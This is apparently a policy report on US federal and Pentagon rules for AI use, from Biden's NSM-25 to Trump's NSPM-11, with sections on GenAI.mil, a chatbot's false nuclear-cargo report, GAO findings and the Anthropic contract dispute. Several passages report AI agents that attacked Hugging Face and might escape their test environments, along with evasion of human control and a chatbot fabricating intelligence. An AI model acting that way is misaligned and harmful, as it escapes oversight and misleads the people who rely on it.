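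Agencies could proceed with uses that the framework called "high impact" if they followed minimum practices. These uses included work on chemical, biological or nuclear materials that might accidentally be turned into weapons, and malicious software that lets AI write code without human oversight in ways that risk the software spreading by itself or damaging critical infrastructure. The agency had to record the system's expected benefits, its risks and the ways it might fail, then test it in a realistic setting. If the tests did not confirm that the system worked and that its risks were sufficiently under control, the agency "should not use" it, which is the instruction in these orders most likely to stop a deployment.

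The rule had weak points. Each agency decided for itself whether a use was high impact, and needed an independent review only "to the extent practicable". Its Chief AI Officer could also waive a minimum practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". But the officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year. The officer could waive only these practices, so nobody at an agency could waive the nuclear ban.

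If the agencies of Adams, Baker and Clark had classed their network-defence agent as high impact, each file would have contained a written risk assessment as well as a signature, which would have made officials' beliefs easier to see.

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the practices. Biden left office three months before that deadline, so he never had to enforce the rule against an agency that badly wanted to use a system.

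### What Biden's drafters had been told

Biden's staff had received a much stronger warning than anything in the memorandum. In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a small American company, published a study that the State Department had commissioned. Gladstone warned that advanced AI could threaten human extinction, through weapons or loss of control, and recommended legal limits on the computing power developers could use to train a model. Commissioning the study did not commit the department to its conclusions, but officials had access to the argument.

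The influence of Gladstone's study is hard to find in any order. The study appeared too late to affect order 14110, which already covered weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control and models that copy themselves. NSM-25 followed seven months after the study, and its tests for autonomous malicious behaviour address one of Gladstone's main concerns. But Biden had named much the same dangers a year earlier, so the overlap does not show that Gladstone changed anyone's mind. He also did not adopt the study's most demanding advice, since NSM-25 left the testing of frontier models voluntary. The memorandum has a classified annex that could reflect the study, but outsiders cannot check.

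Gladstone was one of several sources of advice. In order 14110, the White House had asked the Department of Homeland Security to report to the president on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had told the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. A lack of warnings cannot explain why the rules for agencies' own use of AI contained so little about catastrophe in the autumn of 2024. The drafters may have thought that such dangers would come from people misusing companies' models, and that an agency's own systems would fail in more ordinary ways.

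### Trump's first orders

Trump revoked Biden's executive order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed executive order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The two-page order makes American "global AI dominance" the goal of policy. It names no catastrophic risk, forbids no use of AI and requires no tests. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), calls Biden's order "dangerous" because of the burdens it placed on companies.

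Order 14179 could nonetheless weaken the rules for agencies. Trump told his advisers to review everything officials had done under order 14110 and identify any actions that obstructed the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions and, if they couldn't do so immediately, grant every exemption the old rules allowed. Biden had issued NSM-25 to carry out order 14110, so this review could cover the memorandum and its framework.

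Trump did not formally rescind NSM-25 until June 2026. The requirement to test high-impact systems or not use them therefore remained formally in effect for more than 13 months after the compliance deadline, under an administration that had asked for exemptions from rules it considered obstacles. The orders do not show whether any agency gave up or delayed a system in that period.

Civilian agencies kept some minimum practices under Trump. He had given the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise Biden's rules for these agencies, and it issued the replacement ten days late, on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), also called M-25-21, still required agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer and manage the risks of high-impact AI.

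The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) set out the administration's wider programme. In an opening statement, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes it as a plan for winning a race with China through innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy and security. The plan also recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for catastrophic hazards such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the government invest in research on controlling AI. But its goals are nonbinding, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery notes in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, so they did not require any agency to delay a system.

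| Text | Catastrophic risks named | Uses forbidden | Tests before fielding | Who may waive a rule | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (October 2023) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; evasion of human control | Left to later rules | Developers report their results; agencies' duties left to later rules | Left to later rules | 90 days for developers' reporting; 270 days to propose a memorandum |
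| NSM-25 (October 2024) | The same weapons; cyberattack; autonomous malicious behaviour | Left to the framework | Voluntary tests of companies' models; agencies test their own systems | Left to the framework | 180 days to test two frontier models |
| Framework (October 2024) | Nuclear decisions without a human; weapons materials; self-spreading malicious code | Nine, including removing humans from nuclear decisions | High-impact systems, or the agency should not use them | Chief AI Officers, for a year, renewable; bans not included | 180 days to begin minimum practices |
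| Order 14179 (January 2025) | None | None | None | Agencies grant existing exemptions from rules found to be obstacles | 180 days for an action plan; 60 days to revise civilian rules |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Cyberattack; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | None | Recommended only | No binding rules to waive | None binding |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | None in the public text | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance | Required, with no stated timing or pass mark | Agency heads, for a year, only to keep a supplier | 90 or 120 days for follow-up documents |

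### NSPM-11 clause by clause

When Trump signed NSPM-11, there was a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Officials were also worried about the power of new models. The article reports that Mythos, an Anthropic model that can rapidly find weaknesses in computer networks, had become a major driver of government discussions about AI. The drafters therefore knew of at least one way AI could be seriously misused. They had less reason to write about loss of control, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not cause it.

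A short clause in NSPM-11 rescinds Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework, since Biden issued it to carry out NSM-25. This ends the framework's nine bans, minimum practices and waivers. It also ends NSM-25's requirement that the Commerce and Energy departments report to the president every year on the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. NSPM-11 has no equivalent requirement, although another order could restore the reports.

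Trump then sets out four "pillars" of policy. Under adoption, agencies must find missions that AI can improve and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum gives no criteria for deciding which barriers are unnecessary. Under adaptation, agencies should use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, choose systems suited to the intended use, and build their own only if security or the mission requires it.

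The assurance pillar is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It requires all AI that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A robust system maintains its performance in varied conditions, including ones its designers did not intend it for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. An agency that could establish that a system had all four properties would have a strong defence against loss of control.

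The sentence on testing is narrower, requiring testing and evaluation to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. Steerability, controllability and robustness are not on the list, so testers could comply without checking for them. The sentence also does not require agencies to test before fielding, or specify what they must do if a system fails. An official could still argue that a system that fails a test of control does not meet the pillar's general requirement, but the framework had made that consequence explicit.

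The accountability rules bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and they hold commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Holding people responsible works best for mistakes small enough to investigate afterwards. It is a weaker safeguard against catastrophe, because a commander who expects the system to work will not fear punishment, and nobody can undo the harm.

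A definition near the end of the memorandum suggests that the drafters expected AI systems to perform poorly or lose data. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for and recovering from a system's degraded performance or its loss or leakage of data, including malfunctions and hostile attacks. This may not cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which may lose no data and perform extremely well. The public text assigns nobody a task that uses the term.

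### Deadlines and aims

Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, so its deadlines of 90 and 120 days fell on 3 September and 3 October.

| Deadline | What officials must do |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update the autonomous-weapons directive; issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems; issue the classified annex; plan for computing power and a test range |
| 3 October 2026 | Change procurement so that new models arrive quickly from several suppliers; submit standard test methods for review; write a joint strategy on AI risk; set up security partnerships with companies; begin sharing data and models; introduce a training curriculum; start a reserve of outside experts |
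| No date | Ensure that systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable; test them; prioritise research on these properties; end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy |

The requirements most relevant to catastrophe are thus among those without a deadline. They are still orders, since Trump wrote that agencies "shall" meet them, but nobody can say when an agency is late. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists terminating contracts among the 90-day tasks, but the memorandum sets no deadline for that either.

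Officials had to update procurement and submit standard test methods by the same day, but the test methods then had to go through a White House review before publication. Agencies could therefore begin buying models before a common way of testing them existed. Small Wars Journal describes the memorandum as treating speed and safety as parallel processes instead of making one wait for the other. The Pentagon had already announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

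Trump's memorandum sets an early deadline for a new version of the policy on autonomous weapons, but does not say whether it should be stricter or looser. The new version must respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon must review it every year.

Under Biden's framework, an agency needed a waiver to skip a safety practice. The only waiver in NSPM-11 instead lets an agency head keep a supplier whose conduct conflicts with the policy, for up to a year, if national security requires it. Such a supplier might, for example, repeatedly insist on being able to disable its own model.

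### Two readings of the memorandum

Critics of NSPM-11 say it removes safeguards, while defenders say it keeps them and reduces delay. The privacy advocacy group EPIC makes the critics' case in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that Biden's framework gave agencies concrete steps and that NSPM-11 offers nothing comparable.

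The wording largely supports EPIC. Only the bans concerning free speech and surveillance, out of nine, have a clear counterpart, and the rule against using a system that fails its tests has none. The president's general instructions on AI also no longer include the nuclear ban, although other American rules still cover nuclear launch. EPIC is concerned with civil liberties, and most of what Trump removed protected people's rights, while few of the original provisions were aimed at catastrophe.

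Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable in their separate essays in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He writes that, in practice, its standard means agencies test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and can cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. Of these, only monitoring is explicit in the text. "Corrective action as needed" could mean a shutdown or a software update the following week. Nguyen describes how a careful agency might apply NSPM-11, but a careless one could comply while doing much less.

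He also contrasts Biden's use of a civilian standards body for testing with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. That overstates the change, because Biden had already left agencies to evaluate the systems they meant to use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging-technology policy, sees more continuity than change. Horowitz is right about the aims, since both presidents wanted faster adoption, agencies that test their own systems, and humans accountable for the results. But he doubts that this White House will carry out a policy of responsible use, and the wording of a memorandum cannot show whether it will.

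The administration's claim that Biden's rules caused harmful delay is also hard to confirm. In its fact sheet on NSPM-11, the White House says NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers, but it gives no example of a system that the rules held up. The charge about suppliers fits poorly with NSM-25, in which the Biden White House asked for faster procurement, simpler processes for inexperienced companies and a competitive market. Following minimum practices takes time, so some delay is plausible, but neither document includes an estimate of it.

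The defenders' better argument is that NSPM-11 is unfinished. Trump ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". Those rules contain risk practices for high-impact AI, so the new policy could restore much of what the framework required. But the drafters decide what is appropriate, so they could also copy little from the civilian rules.

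Outsiders may struggle to find out which course they took. Officials will publish the test methods only "where appropriate", so an agency may have met its deadline even if no public version appears. Any guidance that is published will be unusually informative because news of the attack on Hugging Face broke in July 2026, after Trump had signed NSPM-11 but before any of its deadlines. The people writing the guidance therefore had evidence of runaway agents that the memorandum's drafters lacked. If they took it seriously, their test methods should cover agents that try to leave their assigned environment, and their governance policy should state who must shut such an agent down.

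## How the Pentagon tests and approves AI for use

The guidance that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 will enter an approval system that already treats autonomous weapons and chatbots very differently. A weapon that chooses its own targets generally has to be approved twice by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, while a chatbot needs no such approval, although up to two million Pentagon staff now use one in a single week. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot helped an analyst write a false report about nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship, and American forces were preparing to board the ship before anyone noticed the mistake.

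### Approving an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an essay by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quotes the directive's central rule, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Under some conditions, a decision that a commander makes hours before the weapon fires may satisfy the rule.

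Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds and attacks enemy radars by itself. The Army sets the requirement, and a programme office hires a company to build the drone. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the plan. They consider, among other things, whether the drone will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operator set. The company and military testers then check the hardware and software and try the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Before the Army can field the drone, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. If the drone's software or surroundings later change substantially, testers must examine it again.

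These rules address machines that behave in ways nobody planned, so they are better suited to catastrophic hazards than most of the Pentagon's other AI rules. However, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and some defensive weapons under human supervision do not need it. The directive also excludes cyber tools and anything that is not a weapon. Adams, Baker and Clark could therefore approve their network-defence agent without the senior review, even if it could do more damage than the drone.

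Trump's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, which appeared after that date, still presents the rule on human judgement as current Pentagon policy. Either the new version keeps the rule or the Pentagon had not yet replaced the old one. The rule's wording is less important than the reviews. A new version could keep that wording and still exempt more weapons from senior review, or let a more junior official grant waivers.

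### How a chatbot reaches two million people

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the requirement for it in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, where he calls for giving the leading models to three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels".

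MeriTalk reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said on 23 September that "maybe 80,000" people in the department had used AI before the platform existed and that up to two million a week were using it now. Emil Michael, the technology lead, had given a figure of 1.5 million for June, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Both men were promoting the platform, and neither figure measures how much people rely on it. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that the department said more than 1.3 million people had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. That averages fewer than four prompts per person per week, so many users probably try the chatbot occasionally while a smaller group uses it heavily.

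Much of the Pentagon's AI work is clerical. Service members use generative AI to draft personnel evaluations and award citations, and the Pentagon has said it uses AI to write reports that Congress requires. A mistake in an award citation harms only the recipient, but the same kind of tool can summarise intercepted messages. The strategy does not set different tests for different classes of use.

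Before software runs on a Pentagon network, an official must sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the security risk of connecting it. The approval mainly covers whether the system protects data and resists intruders, so an official can properly sign one for a chatbot that invents facts. Hegseth wants offices to accept one another's authorisations quickly, which avoids repeated work but can let a flaw that one office misses spread to many others.

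| Step | Autonomous weapon | Chatbot on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirement | A military service or command, for a particular mission | The defense secretary, for almost all staff and tasks |
| Who tests | The developer and military testers, in realistic conditions | Security assessors; the strategy prescribes no test for each use |
| Who signs | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding, unless exempt | The official who authorises the software for the network |
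| Who watches afterwards | The programme office, with new tests after major changes | Platform staff, and users who check their own results |

To narrow this gap, the Cipher Brief essay, written by a former intelligence official, proposes that the Pentagon measure a model's accuracy in a specific mission and accredit it for that use alone, instead of declaring it safe for government in general. A model might then qualify for sorting maintenance records but not for identifying cargo. The essay also argues that safety and performance don't conflict, since an accurate model is a safe one. This holds for errors of fact but is less convincing for agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because they were so capable, and an accuracy test would not have shown whether they would stay inside their test environment.

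### What Hegseth meant by "imperfect alignment"

The January strategy is best known for Hegseth's statement that the risks of not moving fast enough "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's goals match the goals people want it to have. If Hegseth meant this, he was telling the armed forces to accept AI with somewhat wrong goals in order to move faster, and his statement would be the clearest evidence that Pentagon leaders had considered loss of control and decided to risk it.

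The surrounding text suggests a different meaning. The sentence is in a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", just after Hegseth tells the department to manage "cycle time and adoption rates" and just before he orders monthly measurements of how fast projects deploy. Nothing in the paragraph concerns the behaviour of models. Elsewhere in the strategy, he describes his order as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and asks his staff to ensure that existing guidance "aligns with" the new directives, meaning in both places that one policy agrees with another.

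Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the strategy as one of three coordinated memoranda, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January. He repeated the line about alignment in a January speech at SpaceX. He had just complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a National Public Radio story. In that context, imperfect alignment most naturally means starting before every office has agreed.

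The organisational reading fits the paragraph better, so the sentence does not show that Hegseth weighed the danger of misaligned AI and accepted it. Some doubt remains because he never defines the word. The strategy's drafters probably knew its technical meaning, and may have been content with a phrase that covered both meanings.

In the six-page strategy, Hegseth orders work on agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and on turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". He does not discuss what to do if an agent acts outside its instructions. A classified annex could cover this, but most of the staff who will use these systems have only the public text.

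### Speed as the measure of success

Hegseth is more explicit about testing, but one of his sentences is ambiguous. He tells the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this asks officials to remove whatever slows testing, which could mean adding test ranges and speeding up access to data. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing itself one of the obstacles. A manager could therefore cite the sentence to support either shortening a test or funding a better one.

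A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Federal law requires realistic operational tests of major weapons before full production, so the board cannot waive those tests. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so the board seems able to waive its requirements, although the directive gives the deputy secretary the authority to waive its senior review. Hegseth does not say which rule prevails.

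The strategy also requires new models to reach users within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Unless a company grants early access, testers have at most 30 days with each model before it is deployed. A six-week evaluation would have to omit some tests or continue after deployment. The Department of War has no equivalent criterion that favors companies whose models withstand more demanding tests.

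The strategy's metrics also encourage managers to deploy AI quickly. Hegseth wants monthly reports on deployment speed and measures of how many people use each system and how much it helps their missions. He wants use and effect to be the main basis for future funding. Suppose two managers receive the same AI agent in May, and one gives it to 10,000 people at once while the other first spends six weeks testing whether it can get around the limits on its access. The second manager will report a slower deployment and fewer users, and no metric will record any accident her test prevents.

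There is a reasonable case for Hegseth's approach. People who use a system every day find faults that testers miss, and he wants their feedback within days. He also requires designs that let an office replace one component without rebuilding the rest, which would make it easier to remove a bad model. Newer models may also be more reliable. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* observes that recent frontier models are less likely to make things up than older, cheaper chatbots, so a department that waited a year for each model could suffer more ordinary errors. Learning from use works well when mistakes are frequent, small and reversible, but badly when a single mistake would be catastrophic.

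### What ten projects can show

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI projects on 14 October 2026. GAO questioned ten officials, each involved in a different project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help commanders make tactical decisions. GAO compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum, which cover department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

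According to KJZZ, most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.

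The last figure may be the most reassuring of the three, although it sounds alarming, because every system that works in a war has risks and a team that has found some has at least looked. The other four projects may be harmless or too new to assess, or their teams may not have looked hard enough. It is more worrying that three officials could not say whether monitoring would take place. People can correct a system promptly only if somebody is watching it, so monitoring is one of the few measures in the memorandum that would help against both loss of control and ordinary faults.

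GAO's ten projects cannot represent all of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%, and three out of ten with about 7% to 65%. If GAO chose projects because they were important or easy to study, even those ranges do not apply. The answers do show that several projects have such gaps, including some of a kind that could help decide whom the armed forces attack. The people who gave those answers also had little reason to exaggerate their own teams' failings.

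The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. This GAO finding does not depend on a sample. GAO wrote that the department "is unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing", although officials on the projects had said that more access to people who understood the tenets would make them easier to follow. By the tests set out at the start, the government has named a concern but declined to fully staff the office meant to address it.

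The tenets were also weak from the beginning. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that staff should implement them, but they lacked the force of an instruction. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the responsibilities and meeting schedules of the office in charge of AI oversight and address the understaffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, too early to conclude much from the delay.

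### Fewer independent testers

Staff in a programme office want their system to succeed, so Congress created a separate Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in the 1980s. The director's office oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports its findings to the defense secretary and Congress. In a memorandum of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

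The armed services have their own test agencies, with far more people, and the office that was cut mostly supervises them, so halving its staff does not halve the Pentagon's testing. It does leave fewer people who can examine a test plan without answering to those who want the system fielded. Each of the 46 remaining staff has about twice as much to oversee, just as the Pentagon is adding AI systems that vendors update every few months. Hegseth made the cut before the AI strategy existed, to reduce costs and improve efficiency, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about AI. It is better evidence that he was willing to lose staff who could have learned to test frontier models.

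This office would not have reviewed most uses of GenAI.mil anyway, because it works mainly on large programmes with test plans, not on uses such as an analyst opening a chatbot in a browser.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes the use of such a chatbot in intelligence work. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

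The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts the events CNN's sources described. An analyst in Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's manifest, combining public material with classified signals intelligence. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Recipients treated it like any other report, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

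Four sources told CNN about the move towards an interception. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and called off the boarding.

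A late human review of the underlying evidence therefore caught the error. No test of the chatbot or approval of the software had caught it, and neither had the analyst or the report's first readers. The second use of AI probably made the error harder for them to spot, because a clumsy summary might have raised questions that a well-formatted report did not. The public accounts do not make clear whether officials always re-examine the evidence before a boarding, which would be a working safeguard, or did so this time only because someone happened to be suspicious. In the second case, the United States avoided a confrontation with China by luck.

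CNN's sources are anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command responded to its questions. The Western Journal attributes the account to the Department of War, apparently by mistake. One source said the report "almost started a war". That is possible but uncertain, since Beijing would have had to respond to a boarding with force, and both governments would have had chances to stop. A serious crisis was much more likely than a war. Even so, the episode shows how military escalation could lead to catastrophe, starting from the kind of error that would be ordinary in office work.

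Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the tool was a chatbot that "probably shouldn't have been used" in that way, not an autonomous weapon or a specialised targeting system, according to The Western Journal. Directive 3000.09 would not have applied to it. Nobody has established whether the analyst used a commercial product or a government one, so the case is not evidence against GenAI.mil in particular. Accrediting tools by use would have helped only if it also stopped analysts from using an unapproved tool for the same task.

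Sources told CNN that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and that analysts have no single set of guidelines for using AI. Some intelligence officials also said rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster. The January strategy creates the same pressure across the Pentagon, though no one has shown that it influenced this analyst.

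Five days after CNN published its story, Stanley acknowledged that any technology carries risks and said, in response to calls to slow the development of advanced AI, that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Slowing development is a much larger step than the ship incident would justify. Requiring a second analyst to check the original evidence behind any AI-assisted report before an armed operation would take some hours but would not amount to disarmament.

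### How far people can be relied on to catch errors

Human review kept the ship case from going wrong, and it is the main safeguard for every chatbot in the table above. Defense One (2026) describes research that casts doubt on that safeguard. Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results and follow the model even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In a separate study, Princeton researchers found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives those users false confidence. Neither study was of analysts planning a military operation, who have training and more reason to be careful, but who also work under time pressure, which rarely makes people check more.

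This becomes more serious as the number of users grows. Suppose, using invented rates, that each week one user in 100,000 puts a dangerous error into a document that others act on, and that reviewers catch 95% of these errors. With 80,000 users, about two errors a year would get through. With two million users, about 52 would, and if reviewers became slightly less attentive and caught only 90%, that number would double to 104. Most of these errors would still cause no harm, but a safeguard that was adequate for a small group of enthusiasts may be too weak once most of the department uses AI.

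Human review had already failed to prevent one disaster that year. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing 157 people, about 123 of them children, according to United Nations investigators. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, reported that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System. Maven is an AI-enabled tool that, unlike the chatbot in the ship case, was built to find targets.

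It is hard to say how much AI is to blame. Tyler Saltsman, whose company sells the military a rival kind of AI, says the system mistook the school for a military base because it relied on old data. Lynch points out that people make the same mistake without AI, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of bad map information. AI that recognised targets more reliably than soldiers do could also reduce civilian casualties. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that misidentification had caused about half of the civilian casualties attributed to American forces in one analysis of the war in Afghanistan. The Pentagon would need careful tests in realistic conditions to find out whether a system was that reliable.

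### A committee for more advanced AI

People worry more about losing control of future AI systems than of the chatbots and targeting tools of 2026. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the defense secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to consider those future systems. The law makes the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs its chairs.

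The committee's main task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence, and for reducing their risks. It also has to forecast how the technology will develop, study what rivals are doing and consider how people would keep the ability to override such systems. This mandate comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk than anything in Hegseth's strategy. But it came from Congress, so it is better evidence of concern there than in the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the strategy three weeks after the act became law, and the public text does not mention the committee.

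The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and closes at the end of that year. It had published nothing that helps judge the Pentagon's 2026 deployment decisions, but its report is not yet due. The act does not let the committee block or delay a system, so its influence will depend on its chairs, who both have power over deployment. The vice chairman takes part in the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive those reviews. Under the January strategy, the deputy secretary also receives a monthly report on how fast the department is putting AI into use.

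## How AI contracts are written, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The contract under which a government buys an AI model can limit its uses before anyone tests or approves the model. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because the company would not drop contract limits that barred mass surveillance of Americans and what it called lethal autonomous warfare. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the exclusion was legal. Both sides argued mainly about who may set limits on military AI, and neither rested its case on loss of control over AI.

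### How a contract can carry a safety condition

A developer's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with its model. An "any lawful use" term lets the government use the model for any legal purpose, even one the usage policy prohibits. Developers can also build limits into the product by training the model to refuse some requests or adding software that detects and blocks them. A contract can give the buyer the right to test each version before using it and require the supplier to report faults.

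The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the controls on two versions of Claude. Anthropic trains the commercial version to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that can interrupt harmful activity, and requires customers to follow a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has weaker safeguards. Its monitoring software scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. The two limits therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, because Anthropic might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them.

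The Pentagon already had extensive opportunities to test Claude. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude evaluate each new model before operational use, with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. A delivered model does not change until the customer replaces it with a newly trained one.

Agencies can use contract clauses to enforce NSPM-11's rule that no supplier may be able to disable a model the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in a deployed model therefore cannot switch it off and has to persuade the government to act. This makes prompt fault reports more important, but Trump did not tell agencies to require them. He also did not ask for clauses requiring developers to forecast the risks of their coming models. Such forecasts would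 help testers, who may have only 30 days with a new model under Hegseth's January strategy, know in advance what to look for.

### Four awards and one refusal

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating AI across the department. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always contained the two limits.

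The limits became a problem in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two. In his strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put a term allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services.

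Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead, in emails that Judge Rita Lin later reviewed. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

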